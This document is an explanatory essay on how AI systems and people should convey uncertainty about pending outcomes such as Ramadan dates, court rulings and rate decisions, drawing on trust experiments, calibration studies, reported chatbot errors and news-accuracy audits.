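| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The comparison slightly favors the numerical range over the verbal warning. Readers who saw the range could tell that the figure was accurate to within about 5%, while those who saw the warning could imagine a much larger error. It may be reasonable for readers to trust the number less after such a warning, because they have less information about the size of the error.

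The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly more uncertain than those who read plain "3.9%", but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, followed this up with an international survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source.

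### When a number stands beside the word

In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, a single cautious word was the least effective way to convey uncertainty. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news article about a fall in UK unemployment. "An estimated 116,000" seemed no more uncertain to them than "116,000". When the article included the margin of error, "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)", readers noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure less, which seems right for such a rough estimate. In another experiment, on migration, the word "around" also failed to convey uncertainty.

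In the second experiment, the warning said that the unemployment figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, but the choice of word made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was. Doubling or halving the numerical range made no significant difference either, perhaps because readers didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment.

A probability is easier to interpret than a margin of error because people generally know it runs from 0 to 100%. Writing "likely, about 70%" should therefore remove much of the disagreement about what "likely" means, although these experiments didn't test that combination.

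### Judging a model's confidence from its wording

People who use an AI model usually see only its words, even if the software behind it could report a probability for each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge a model's accuracy from its wording. Each participant read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

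In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

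The other 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with the stated level of confidence, and also with the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident in explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words than in ones about a third as long, and least confident in a single sentence of nine words. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long discussion of precedent could similarly make a court forecast more convincing without making it any better.

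Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers judged the answers in this subset more accurately. Because this was a simulation with existing data, it doesn't show whether readers would keep reacting this way if a model always matched its wording to its confidence. The three models are also old. The result still supports Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), who want models to signal their confidence in words because models are often overconfident.

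### How models read and choose the words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number for each of eleven probability words, ten times per model. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. They gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the human values, but tended to rate the other words higher than people did. For "possible", the models' average was about 51, compared with 37 for people.

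For pairs of opposites, the published sums make it possible to work out how far the models' average values exceed people's:

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 points |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

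The researchers suspected that the excess was larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence was weak, with an average difference of about 2 points. An excess of 5 points is small compared with the disagreement among human readers. The human figures also come from studies published decades ago, and people may use the words differently now.

The same team asked each model to choose a word for a number and later to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points. Llama3-8B, a small open model, was off by 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points expected from answering 50 every time. A developer who uses a small model to write up another system's forecasts should check for this kind of error.

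*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models put numerical estimates into words. The models received lists of 100 simulated estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the risk of a catastrophic flood. For each list, they chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the order of a model's phrases follows the order of the numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, although it always chose the same phrases for the same input. The other models scored 0.18 to 0.78 for likelihood and 0.07 to 0.33 for certainty.

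The 0.37 looks worse than it is, partly because the score also drops when a model leaves phrases unused. Under the published formula, a model that used only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. The simulated predictions were also all fairly precise. For events near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from about 7 percentage points to less than 2, so none of them warranted the phrase "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored certainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

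The two studies disagree about which way models mislead readers. Petridis and colleagues expect readers to underestimate the probability a model is expressing, because the model attaches a higher number to the same word than they do. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared models' choices with ranges set by experts and found that all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point on average. Neither study showed the models' sentences to readers. The first based its conclusion on how models interpret isolated words, and the second used experts' definitions instead of ordinary people's.

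Asking a model for a number makes its answer clearer, but the number may be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that models' stated percentages matched their accuracy less well than their hedged wording did after the researchers converted that wording into probabilities. The models' internal probabilities matched best. Models may also withhold a probability when the user most wants one. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study of medical questions by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability if the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

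### "Expected" and "subject to confirmation"

Van der Bles and colleagues' readers paid little attention to the word "estimated", and someone who reads that Ramadan is "expected" to start on 8 February 2027 may pay just as little to "expected". The word is also ambiguous. "A ruling is expected in June" could mean that the court has scheduled one or that commentators are guessing. "Expected" is not among Petridis and colleagues' eleven words, and a forecaster has no good reason to assign it a standard probability such as 80%.

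"Subject to confirmation" is closer to the explicit warnings in the trust experiments, so readers will probably notice it. But it has the same weakness, since readers can't tell from it how large the doubt is. In 2026, the phrase would have been equally true on the evenings of the Ramadan and Eid announcements, though a forecaster could reasonably have given the printed Saudi date a probability of about 85% before the first and 97% before the second.

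A numerical range for unemployment also has no exact counterpart for a festival date or a ruling, because the possible results are separate. The nearest equivalent is to give the other result and its probability, such as "probably Wednesday, with about a 15% chance of Thursday". Like the range in the experiments, this tells readers how much could change, but they may not trust it equally. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about past and present facts, and they acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

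The experiments also measured trust right after people read the text, before anyone could find out whether the figure was wrong, whereas a pending outcome becomes known within days or months. A warning may therefore reduce trust slightly at first but prevent a larger loss if the date moves. Ülkümen and colleagues mention unpublished results in which people gave forecasters who said "sure" more credit for being right and more blame for being wrong than those who said "chance".

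In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give three groups the same date for Eid. They could tell one group that the date is "expected", tell another that it is "subject to confirmation", and give the third the alternative date and its probability as well. They could then ask participants how likely the date is to change and whether they would buy a non-refundable ticket. After the announcement, they could ask the same people whether they would rely on that source again. They could repeat the study until it included a year in which the date moved.

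## Recorded failures of assistants with dates and results

AI assistants have named the winner of a final before it was played, confirmed a festival that nobody had organised, and denied that 2027 comes after 2026. An assistant can be wrong about the status of an event, rely on a bad source, miscount dates, or state as fact what its evidence barely supports. Single incidents help explain how such errors arise, but measuring how often they occur requires audits of many answers. In an audit from February 2026, the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, but they did far worse when the question contained a mistake.

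### Results announced too early

On Thursday 2 January 2025, the English darts player Luke Littler won his semi-final at the PDC World Championship. On Friday, before that evening's final, some iPhone users saw a notification, apparently from the BBC, that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, Apple's software had written it from a BBC story about the semi-final.

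The software, Apple Intelligence, combines several alerts into one short message. This one correctly covered a failed arrest attempt in South Korea and rising flu cases, but it presented Littler's semi-final win as a World Championship title. The BBC's story was accurate. Most likely the software dropped the word "semi-final" when it shortened a sentence about winning the semi-final of the World Championship. Another summary that day correctly had Littler facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but it also included a false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

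Littler won the final that evening, so someone who saw the alert at lunchtime and the result at night would have had no reason to notice a mistake.

The same feature misreported the status of a court case when it shortened a *New York Times* headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). A warrant is one step in a procedure and may never lead to an arrest.

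The BBC had complained to Apple in December 2024 about an earlier false headline. Apple replied in January, promising an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics thought this was not enough, and readers still could not have told from a label which of three items was false. On 16 January, Apple released a test version of its next iPhone software that disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps (AP, 2025). The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

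In February 2024, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave results for the Super Bowl before it was played. On 11 February, the day of the game, a user asked a chatbot for the betting odds, and it replied that the San Francisco 49ers had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs 34–28 the day before. Geo News' *Google, Microsoft chatbots generate fictional Super Bowl stats, highlighting GenAI's limitations* (2024) reports that Copilot also had the 49ers winning, by 24–21, while Gemini's invented player statistics favoured the Chiefs. Kansas City won the game 25–22 in overtime.

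The user had asked for a forecast, so the bookmakers' odds would have been a good answer. Instead, the chatbot reported a score with full confidence and no real source, though the game had not yet been played. The reply gave that day's date correctly but still put the game a day too early.

Real sources don't always prevent this either. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reports that during the 2026 Winter Olympics ChatGPT announced snowboarder Chloe Kim's third straight title before the event took place, citing real sources. The agency attributes this to assistants completing a dominant story before anyone has verified it. A single example can't establish that, but Karkar and Chopra saw something similar when headlines about possible tariffs led a model to predict that the tariffs would arrive on time. Coverage before a final or a ruling often names an expected winner, and an assistant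 can report that expectation as the result.

### A festival nobody had scheduled

The town hall of Jurilovca, a village in Romania's Danube Delta, organises a festival for the fish soup of the Lipovans, a Russian-speaking minority. The festival was first held in 2009, but the town hall didn't hold one in 2026. Sîrbu (2026) reports in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* ("Hundreds of tourists misled by AI") that more than ten coaches and many private cars still turned up for it on the weekend of 5–6 September.

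Travel agencies had been advertising trips to the festival on social media since the beginning of summer, before ChatGPT confirmed the event. They gave different dates, in late August, early September and mid-September, and none of them had asked the town hall. When the town hall told them to withdraw the offers, some apologised and some dropped the trips without explanation, but a few insisted that the festival was on because they had seen it on the internet. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) also places the false news on social media before ChatGPT's confirmation.

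Many visitors told the village that they had checked with an AI assistant. The town hall then asked ChatGPT whether the festival was taking place, and it answered yes, that weekend, on 4–5 September.

ChatGPT's wrong answer probably came from the agencies' adverts, although none of these reports identifies its sources. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) also calls this likely, and adds that some agencies cited AI to the mayor as proof that the festival was going ahead. If ChatGPT did draw on the adverts, that proof was circular, and a tourist who checked an advert with ChatGPT may have got the same advert's claims back.

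It is also unclear how many people came because of ChatGPT. Those who had bought an agency package already had a reason to travel, and ChatGPT removed a doubt that might have kept them at home.

The source was mainly at fault, but ChatGPT was also overconfident. The agencies' dates contradicted each other, which should have suggested that no official date existed. It is hard to look up whether an event is unscheduled, because organisers seldom publish a notice about an event they aren't planning. The mayor, Eugen Ion, argued that the village could not have held such a large event without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement meant there was no festival. The town hall's silence would have been weak evidence in June, when it might still have announced a date, but it was close to conclusive in the first week of September.

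### False deadlines and old news

An assistant can also treat an open matter as closed. After Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave false information about the deadlines for putting a nominee on the ballot in nine states. In a public letter to Musk quoted by the German broadcaster DW, Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, wrote that within hours of Biden's announcement Grok had produced false headlines saying Vice President Kamala Harris would be ineligible in several states. This kind of error can do more lasting harm than treating a closed matter as open, because people who think a deadline has passed may give up, when they would usually check again if they thought a decision was still to come.

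Earlier in 2024, AI experts and election officials from both parties tested chatbots, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on questions about voting in the presidential primaries. They found that the answers included false and misleading information that could keep people from voting (Fortune, 2024). Those models are now more than two years old.

Perhaps more often, assistants report an outdated status. During the 2026 Olympics, according to Seer Interactive, Meta AI still described the skier Lindsey Vonn as retired since 2019, although she had returned to compete. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found an answer in which Grok corrected an earlier error but wrongly denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

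Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a July 2026 test in which 15 assistants each received 50 questions in German and 50 in English. The assistants missed 242 real changes but never invented one in 195 opportunities. Those that visibly searched on every question stayed up to date, unlike those that relied on stored knowledge.

Finding no errors in 195 trials is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5% by the rule of three, and probably somewhat more, because several assistants faced the same questions. The test also provides little evidence about premature results. Newspapers spend weeks discussing who will win a final, but the test looked for errors such as an invented price rise, which gets no such coverage because nobody plans it.

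### The wrong year and the wrong weekday

In January 2026, when people asked Google whether 2027 was next year, its AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, answered no. *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one version that put 2027 "two years away from the current year (2026)" and gave 2028 as next year. Another version gave the current year as 2025. A post on X spread the mistake on 6 January, and Elon Musk replied "Room for improvement", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini*.

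Landymore asked other assistants the same question. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with "No" and then corrected themselves in the same reply. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly.

The version that gave the year as 2025 had the wrong present date, while the one that gave 2026 had the right date but miscounted from it. Claude's reply began with "No", then gave the full date, 15 January 2026, and correctly said that next year would be 2027, so it had apparently committed to an answer before working it out. All the wrong replies were also overconfident, because they opened with a flat denial.

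Google's AI Overviews had made a similar mistake in May 2025. Screenshots in Search Engine Land (2025) show them giving conflicting answers about whether it was 2025, including one that put the year at 2024. Google told Android Authority (2025) that the vast majority of AI Overviews were helpful and factual, and that it was working on an update for this type of error. By then, the search engine was giving the right year. Seven months later, a slightly different question produced the new mistake, which suggests that the fix was narrow.

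The evidence on weekdays is thinner. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported in 2025 that even the best model they tested got a fifth of its date calculations wrong. The other evidence is mostly individual complaints. In michelsanti.fr's *A crazy story with ChatGPT, MUST READ*, a user with an interview on Monday 17 February 2025 describes getting a calendar from ChatGPT that made the 17th a Tuesday. The weekdays quoted from 14 to 28 February are all correct for 2026 and 2015, so the assistant may have calculated correctly for the wrong year. In *Why does GPT-4.1 get weekdays wrong in long date tasks?*, a developer reports weekday errors even when the prompt supplied the current date. Errors still occurred occasionally after the developer added a calculator step.

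### Ramadan and Eid

There seems to be no systematic study of how assistants answer questions about moon-sighting dates, and no well-documented incident in which one gave the wrong date for Eid. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because a date that is off by a day looks like the usual difference between countries, and the official announcement soon replaces it.

The nearest research tests other skills. *SPAN* (2025) is a benchmark for reasoning across calendars, including the Islamic calendar and festivals such as Eid al-Fitr. Converting a date by a fixed rule has one right answer, so a model could score full marks and still give a user in Morocco the date from the Saudi calendar. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has multiple-choice questions on the Quran, the recorded sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law.

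*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a specialised assistant for Islamic questions that does address the problem. It takes its dates from the Umm al-Qura calendar and adds to each calendar answer that the actual date depends on local moon sighting and may vary by region. This warning is sensible for next year's Eid but not for last year's, whose date is already settled. It is also the same for every country, although the calendar predicts Saudi announcements much better than Moroccan ones.

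### Why incident reports give no error rate

Since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about each claim they check, before publishing the fact check. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. The charity does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate the error rate. It would be 39% for 100 answers and about 2% for 2,000.

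OpenAI and Google also dispute that the test reflects ordinary use. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that prompting with links to social media posts instead of the image or video files had affected the results. Google also objected to the use of a developer interface, said the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, and Full Fact had seen assistants correct themselves by citing those articles. The retest therefore can't show what a user would have read on the first day. X did not respond.

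An assistant with many users can give many wrong answers even if its error rate is tiny. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If each asked one question a week about a date or result, and one answer in 100,000 was wrong, ChatGPT would give 8,000 wrong answers a week. A far less reliable assistant with few users might never have its errors reported in the news.

People also report some errors much more readily than others. A coachload of disappointed tourists makes the news, and so does a search engine's basic mistake about the year 2027. When an assistant announces a result early and it comes true, as Littler's did, the error usually goes unnoticed.

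Incident databases have their own problems. *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats a whole BBC study, with its many wrong answers, as one incident. The monitor's note on one article about the study describes "realized harms", but according to its note on another, nobody had yet reported actual harm.

Reports disagree about which assistant gave the 34–28 Super Bowl reply. The technology site htxt attributes it to Gemini, and the sports network NESN attributes it to ChatGPT. The user had posted the screenshot in a Reddit forum named after ChatGPT, which may have caused the confusion.

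### Rates from audits of news answers

Audits avoid most of these problems because researchers choose the questions in advance and grade every answer. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 questions from BBC stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots, usually within a day of a story's publication (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

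Each question offered five options. When the researchers tested open answers instead, on a separate day in April, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13%. They also added a subtle false premise to some questions, the kind a person might introduce by misremembering the news. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

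Other audits use different tasks and stricter or looser definitions of a failure. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's study with the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight systems an excerpt and asked which article it came from (Fortune, 2025). Forum AI asked four chatbots about elections and other news (Bloomberg, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online.

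| Audit | Task | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on the day's news | 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Questions with a subtle false premise | 30% to 81%, depending on the chatbot |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Open questions about the news | 45% had a significant issue, 20% an accuracy problem |
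| Tow Center, March 2025 | Identifying an article from an excerpt | More than 60% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |

The 45% in the EBU's study includes answers with poor sourcing, the most common problem at 31%, and answers that lacked context, at 14%, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). It is therefore not the chance of getting a wrong date. The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* notes that the mistakes included wrong dates and invented events, but the published totals don't separate these from other inaccuracies. The broadcasters also have a stake in the subject, since the EBU is pressing regulators to act on AI companies' use of news.

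Assistants have improved. Among answers based on the BBC's own journalism, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first BBC study to 37% in a later one by the EBU and BBC. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions built around false stories from China, Iran and Russia, although some search engines' AI summaries called for more caution. In its reply to the first BBC study, quoted by DW, OpenAI said that ChatGPT helps users discover quality content through summaries, quotes and clear links, but did not address the error rates.

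None of these audits measures how often an assistant reports a pending outcome as settled. Suzgun and colleagues put the current date in their questions, and every question had a right answer among the options. Their questions with false premises come closest to testing this error. If someone asks why the Federal Reserve raised rates when its committee hasn't voted yet, that question also has a false premise, and an assistant that accepts it will explain something that hasn't happened.

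For news that had already broken, failure to find the right source caused more than 70% of the chatbots' errors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always drew the right answer from it. The BBC is unusually easy to find, much easier than a town hall's web page or a local court's list of hearings, so error rates for many pending outcomes are probably higher than these.

Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. If the same happens with questions about festivals, someone who asks in Hindi when Eid is could get a date from a source written for readers in another country.

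## Professional practice and the parts of a good answer

Some professions have written rules for describing undecided matters, and the rules differ on whether to forecast. The Associated Press, a news agency, won't name the likely winner of an election, while US intelligence agencies require their analysts to say how likely an event is. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but OpenAI has discouraged percentages unless someone asks for them. These rules, together with the evidence on forecasts and wording, suggest a five-part answer that fits into a few sentences.

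### Calling an election

No single US government agency counts the votes and declares winners. Meir explains in *How does AP call races?* that the Associated Press (AP) has done both since the middle of the 19th century, and that each call depends on whether a trailing candidate can still catch up.

ABC News' *Why AP called the Arizona Senate race for Ruben Gallego* reports that in the 2024 race, Gallego led Kari Lake by nearly 73,000 votes with an estimated 181,000 ballots left to count. If the two candidates split all of those ballots between them, Lake needed about 70% to catch up. Most of the remaining ballots came from two counties where she had been getting about 46% and 38%, so AP called the race for Gallego.

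AP can usually declare a winner well before officials finish counting. According to WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*, analysts also look at the order of the count, because an early lead may shrink or grow depending on whether officials count postal ballots first or last. But until the result is certain, AP doesn't "make projections or name apparent or likely winners" (WBUR, 2024). It never called the 2000 presidential race between George W. Bush and Al Gore, and it took four days to call the 2020 race for Joe Biden.

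This rule suits elections because voters have already decided the outcome when the count begins, so a premature call would misreport their decision, and readers usually get the answer within hours or days. Someone waiting for a court ruling may have to make plans months before it comes. AP is less strict about courts. After the argument in the *Chatrie* case on phone location records, it reported which way the justices seemed to be leaning, and the Court then ruled the other way. A model can adopt AP's standard for the word "won" and still give a forecast, as long as it labels the forecast as one.

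### Probability words with fixed ranges

Intelligence analysts work for people who have to act before the outcome is known. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, gives analysts two sets of terms with the same ranges:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
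| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges don't always match ordinary usage. In the pooled studies of probability words, people took "unlikely" to mean 20% on average, the bottom of the official range. An analyst who calls a 40% risk "unlikely" is following the standard, but an untrained reader will probably think the risk is about half as large. Officials can learn the table, but most people who ask a chatbot about Eid have never seen it, so a model should give them the number.

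The standard also separates how likely an event is from how good the evidence is, and analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. For a tenancy dispute, an analyst could write: "The tribunal will probably find for the tenant. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have seen only the tenant's documents." Low confidence here means that new documents could change the forecast considerably.

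ODNI also asks analysts to put the main message first, name developments that would change their judgment, and explain how that judgment differs from earlier ones. It tells them not to avoid "difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". AP's reporters avoid such judgments on election night, and both policies make sense for the people they serve.

### Criteria, labels and holidays

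Forecasting platforms write detailed resolution criteria. A well-written question about Ramadan might ask whether Saudi Arabia's Supreme Court will announce by midnight on 17 February 2026, Riyadh time, that the fast begins on 18 February. A conversation rarely needs such careful wording, but if a model names the deciding body, the place and the expected time, the user has most of a resolution criterion and can check the forecast against it later.

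*iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009) sets out a standard format that calendar programs use to exchange events. An organiser can mark an event as tentative, confirmed or cancelled. These labels give the event's status but not its probability, so a date with a 55% chance and one with a 97% chance are both "tentative". None of the three fits an event that nobody has planned, such as the 2026 fish soup festival in Jurilovca that ChatGPT confirmed.

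Gulf governments and employers have to arrange Eid holidays before anyone has looked for the moon. One solution is to fix a rule in advance and leave one day open. In the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, private-sector workers could count on Saturday off, and only their Sunday depended on the length of Ramadan. A model can likewise point out which parts of a plan hold whatever the deciding body announces.

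### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists predictions of the future among the kinds of uncertainty they may face (OpenAI, 2025). A model should mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake would do more harm. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The recommended answer gives the reported and likely reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. Dismissing the question as speculation violates the spec.

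The document also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's best guess has a probability p of being right. A confident answer then scores 4p on average and a hedged one scores 1 + 2p. Above 50% the confident answer always scores more, and below 50% the model does better not to answer, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 10 points, hedging is best between 50% and about 92%. The penalty should depend on the stakes, which OpenAI tells its models to consider.

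The ranking is also hard to apply when the outcome is still open. A day later, someone grading the false alert about Luke Littler's darts title could mistake it for a confident right answer, because he had won by then. Graders have to compare an answer with what was true when the model gave it.

OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty in conversational language such as "I think", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer explicitly requests them. This keeps ordinary conversation natural, but it is a poor default for pending outcomes because people interpret such phrases so differently. Developers of travel or legal products can request percentages in their instructions, and users can ask "How likely is that?"

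OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions like "Why did the court reject the appeal?" when the court hasn't ruled. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision that reorganised the document around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

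Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and values it wants its models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's statement that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". This sets a goal but not a format, so Claude could express its uncertainty with either a word or a percentage.

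### Five parts

Each part of a good answer guards against a problem that researchers or reporters have documented:

| Part | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The status | Apple's alert and two chatbots announced sports results before the event |
| The most likely result, with a probability | Readers attach very different numbers to words such as "possible" |
| The alternative, with its probability | A vague warning costs more trust than a numerical range and doesn't convey the size of the doubt |
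| Who decides, and when | Saudi Arabia and Singapore celebrated Eid 2026 on different days, and experts expected the tariff ruling weeks too early |
| What to do meanwhile | Tourists travelled to Jurilovca for a festival that nobody had organised |

An answer should start with the status and the most likely result, following ODNI's rule about the main message. The other parts can be very short, and a model can leave some out. For example, mentioning an alternative result adds little if its chance is 1% and nothing depends on it. Even then, the model should state the status, because doing so takes only a few words and the user can't infer the status from a date alone.

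### Three questions, before and after

Suppose someone in Riyadh asked on 10 February 2026 when Ramadan would start. A good answer would have been:

> Saudi Arabia hasn't announced the date yet. It will probably be Wednesday 18 February (about 85%), and otherwise Thursday 19 February. The Supreme Court will decide on the evening of Tuesday 17 February. Some astronomers expect Thursday because the moon won't be visible on Tuesday, but the court usually follows the official calendar, which lists Wednesday. If you're booking something for the first day of fasting, it would be safer if you can move it.

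The sentence about astronomers is there because the user might well see "Thursday" in the news and think the model had made a mistake. After the announcement, all of the forecasting can go:

> Ramadan starts tomorrow, Wednesday 18 February, in Saudi Arabia. The Supreme Court announced it this evening.

An importer who asked in January 2026 whether the Supreme Court would strike down President Trump's tariffs needed a less definite answer about timing:

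> The Court hasn't ruled yet. The government will probably lose, since prediction markets put its chance of winning at only about one in three. The other two-thirds includes the chance of a mixed ruling that would keep some of the tariffs. The Court doesn't say in advance when it will decide a particular case, but it normally finishes its term by early July. It makes sense to budget for the tariffs until then and to keep records of what you pay in case you can claim it back.

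On 20 February, the answer became:

> The Court struck down the tariffs 6–3 today because the 1977 law the president relied on doesn't authorise them. We don't yet know whether you'll get back what you've paid or whether the administration will impose new tariffs under other laws.

The ruling settled one question and raised two new ones for the importer. If the importer asks about refunds, the model should again start with the status of that question and give it its own probability.

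The evening before the Federal Reserve's July 2026 decision, a borrower could have asked what would happen to interest rates:

> The Fed will announce its decision tomorrow afternoon. It will probably leave rates at 3.50–3.75% (about a 72% chance, based on prices on the prediction market Kalshi). The main alternative is a rise. If you're about to fix a mortgage, you could ask the lender tonight whether your quoted rate will still be available after the announcement.

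The next evening, a shorter answer was enough:

> The Fed left rates unchanged today, at 3.50–3.75%. Three of the twelve voting members wanted a rise. The next decision is in September.

It is easy to write convincing forecasts after the event, but none of these three figures depends on the result. The 85% comes from the record of Saudi announcements up to 2025, and the other two come from prices at the time. The more likely outcome occurred in all three cases. If the probabilities were right, the chance of that was only about 40%, and the answers would have been just as good if the less likely outcome had occurred in one case.

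A model that can't search has to change the second answer in each pair. If it is asked on 20 February when Ramadan began, it can work out from the date that the court must have decided by now. It should say so, add that it can't see the announcement, and give Wednesday as the more likely date. In the tariff case, it can't tell whether the Court has ruled, because the ruling had no fixed date.

### When flexibility is worth the price

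Suppose a traveller can either pay 40 extra for a ticket with free changes or buy an ordinary ticket and lose 400 if the date turns out to be wrong. If p is the chance that the date is wrong, the expected loss on the ordinary ticket is 400p. Flexibility is worth buying when 400p is more than 40, which means p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of flexibility divided by the loss it prevents.

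| Date the traveller needs | Chance of another date | Expected loss on an ordinary ticket | Cheaper choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Ramadan 2026 in Saudi Arabia | 15% | 60 | Flexible ticket |
| Eid al-Fitr 2026 in Saudi Arabia | 3% | 12 | Ordinary ticket |
| Start of Ramadan in a neighbour that often follows Saudi Arabia | 40% | 160 | Flexible ticket |

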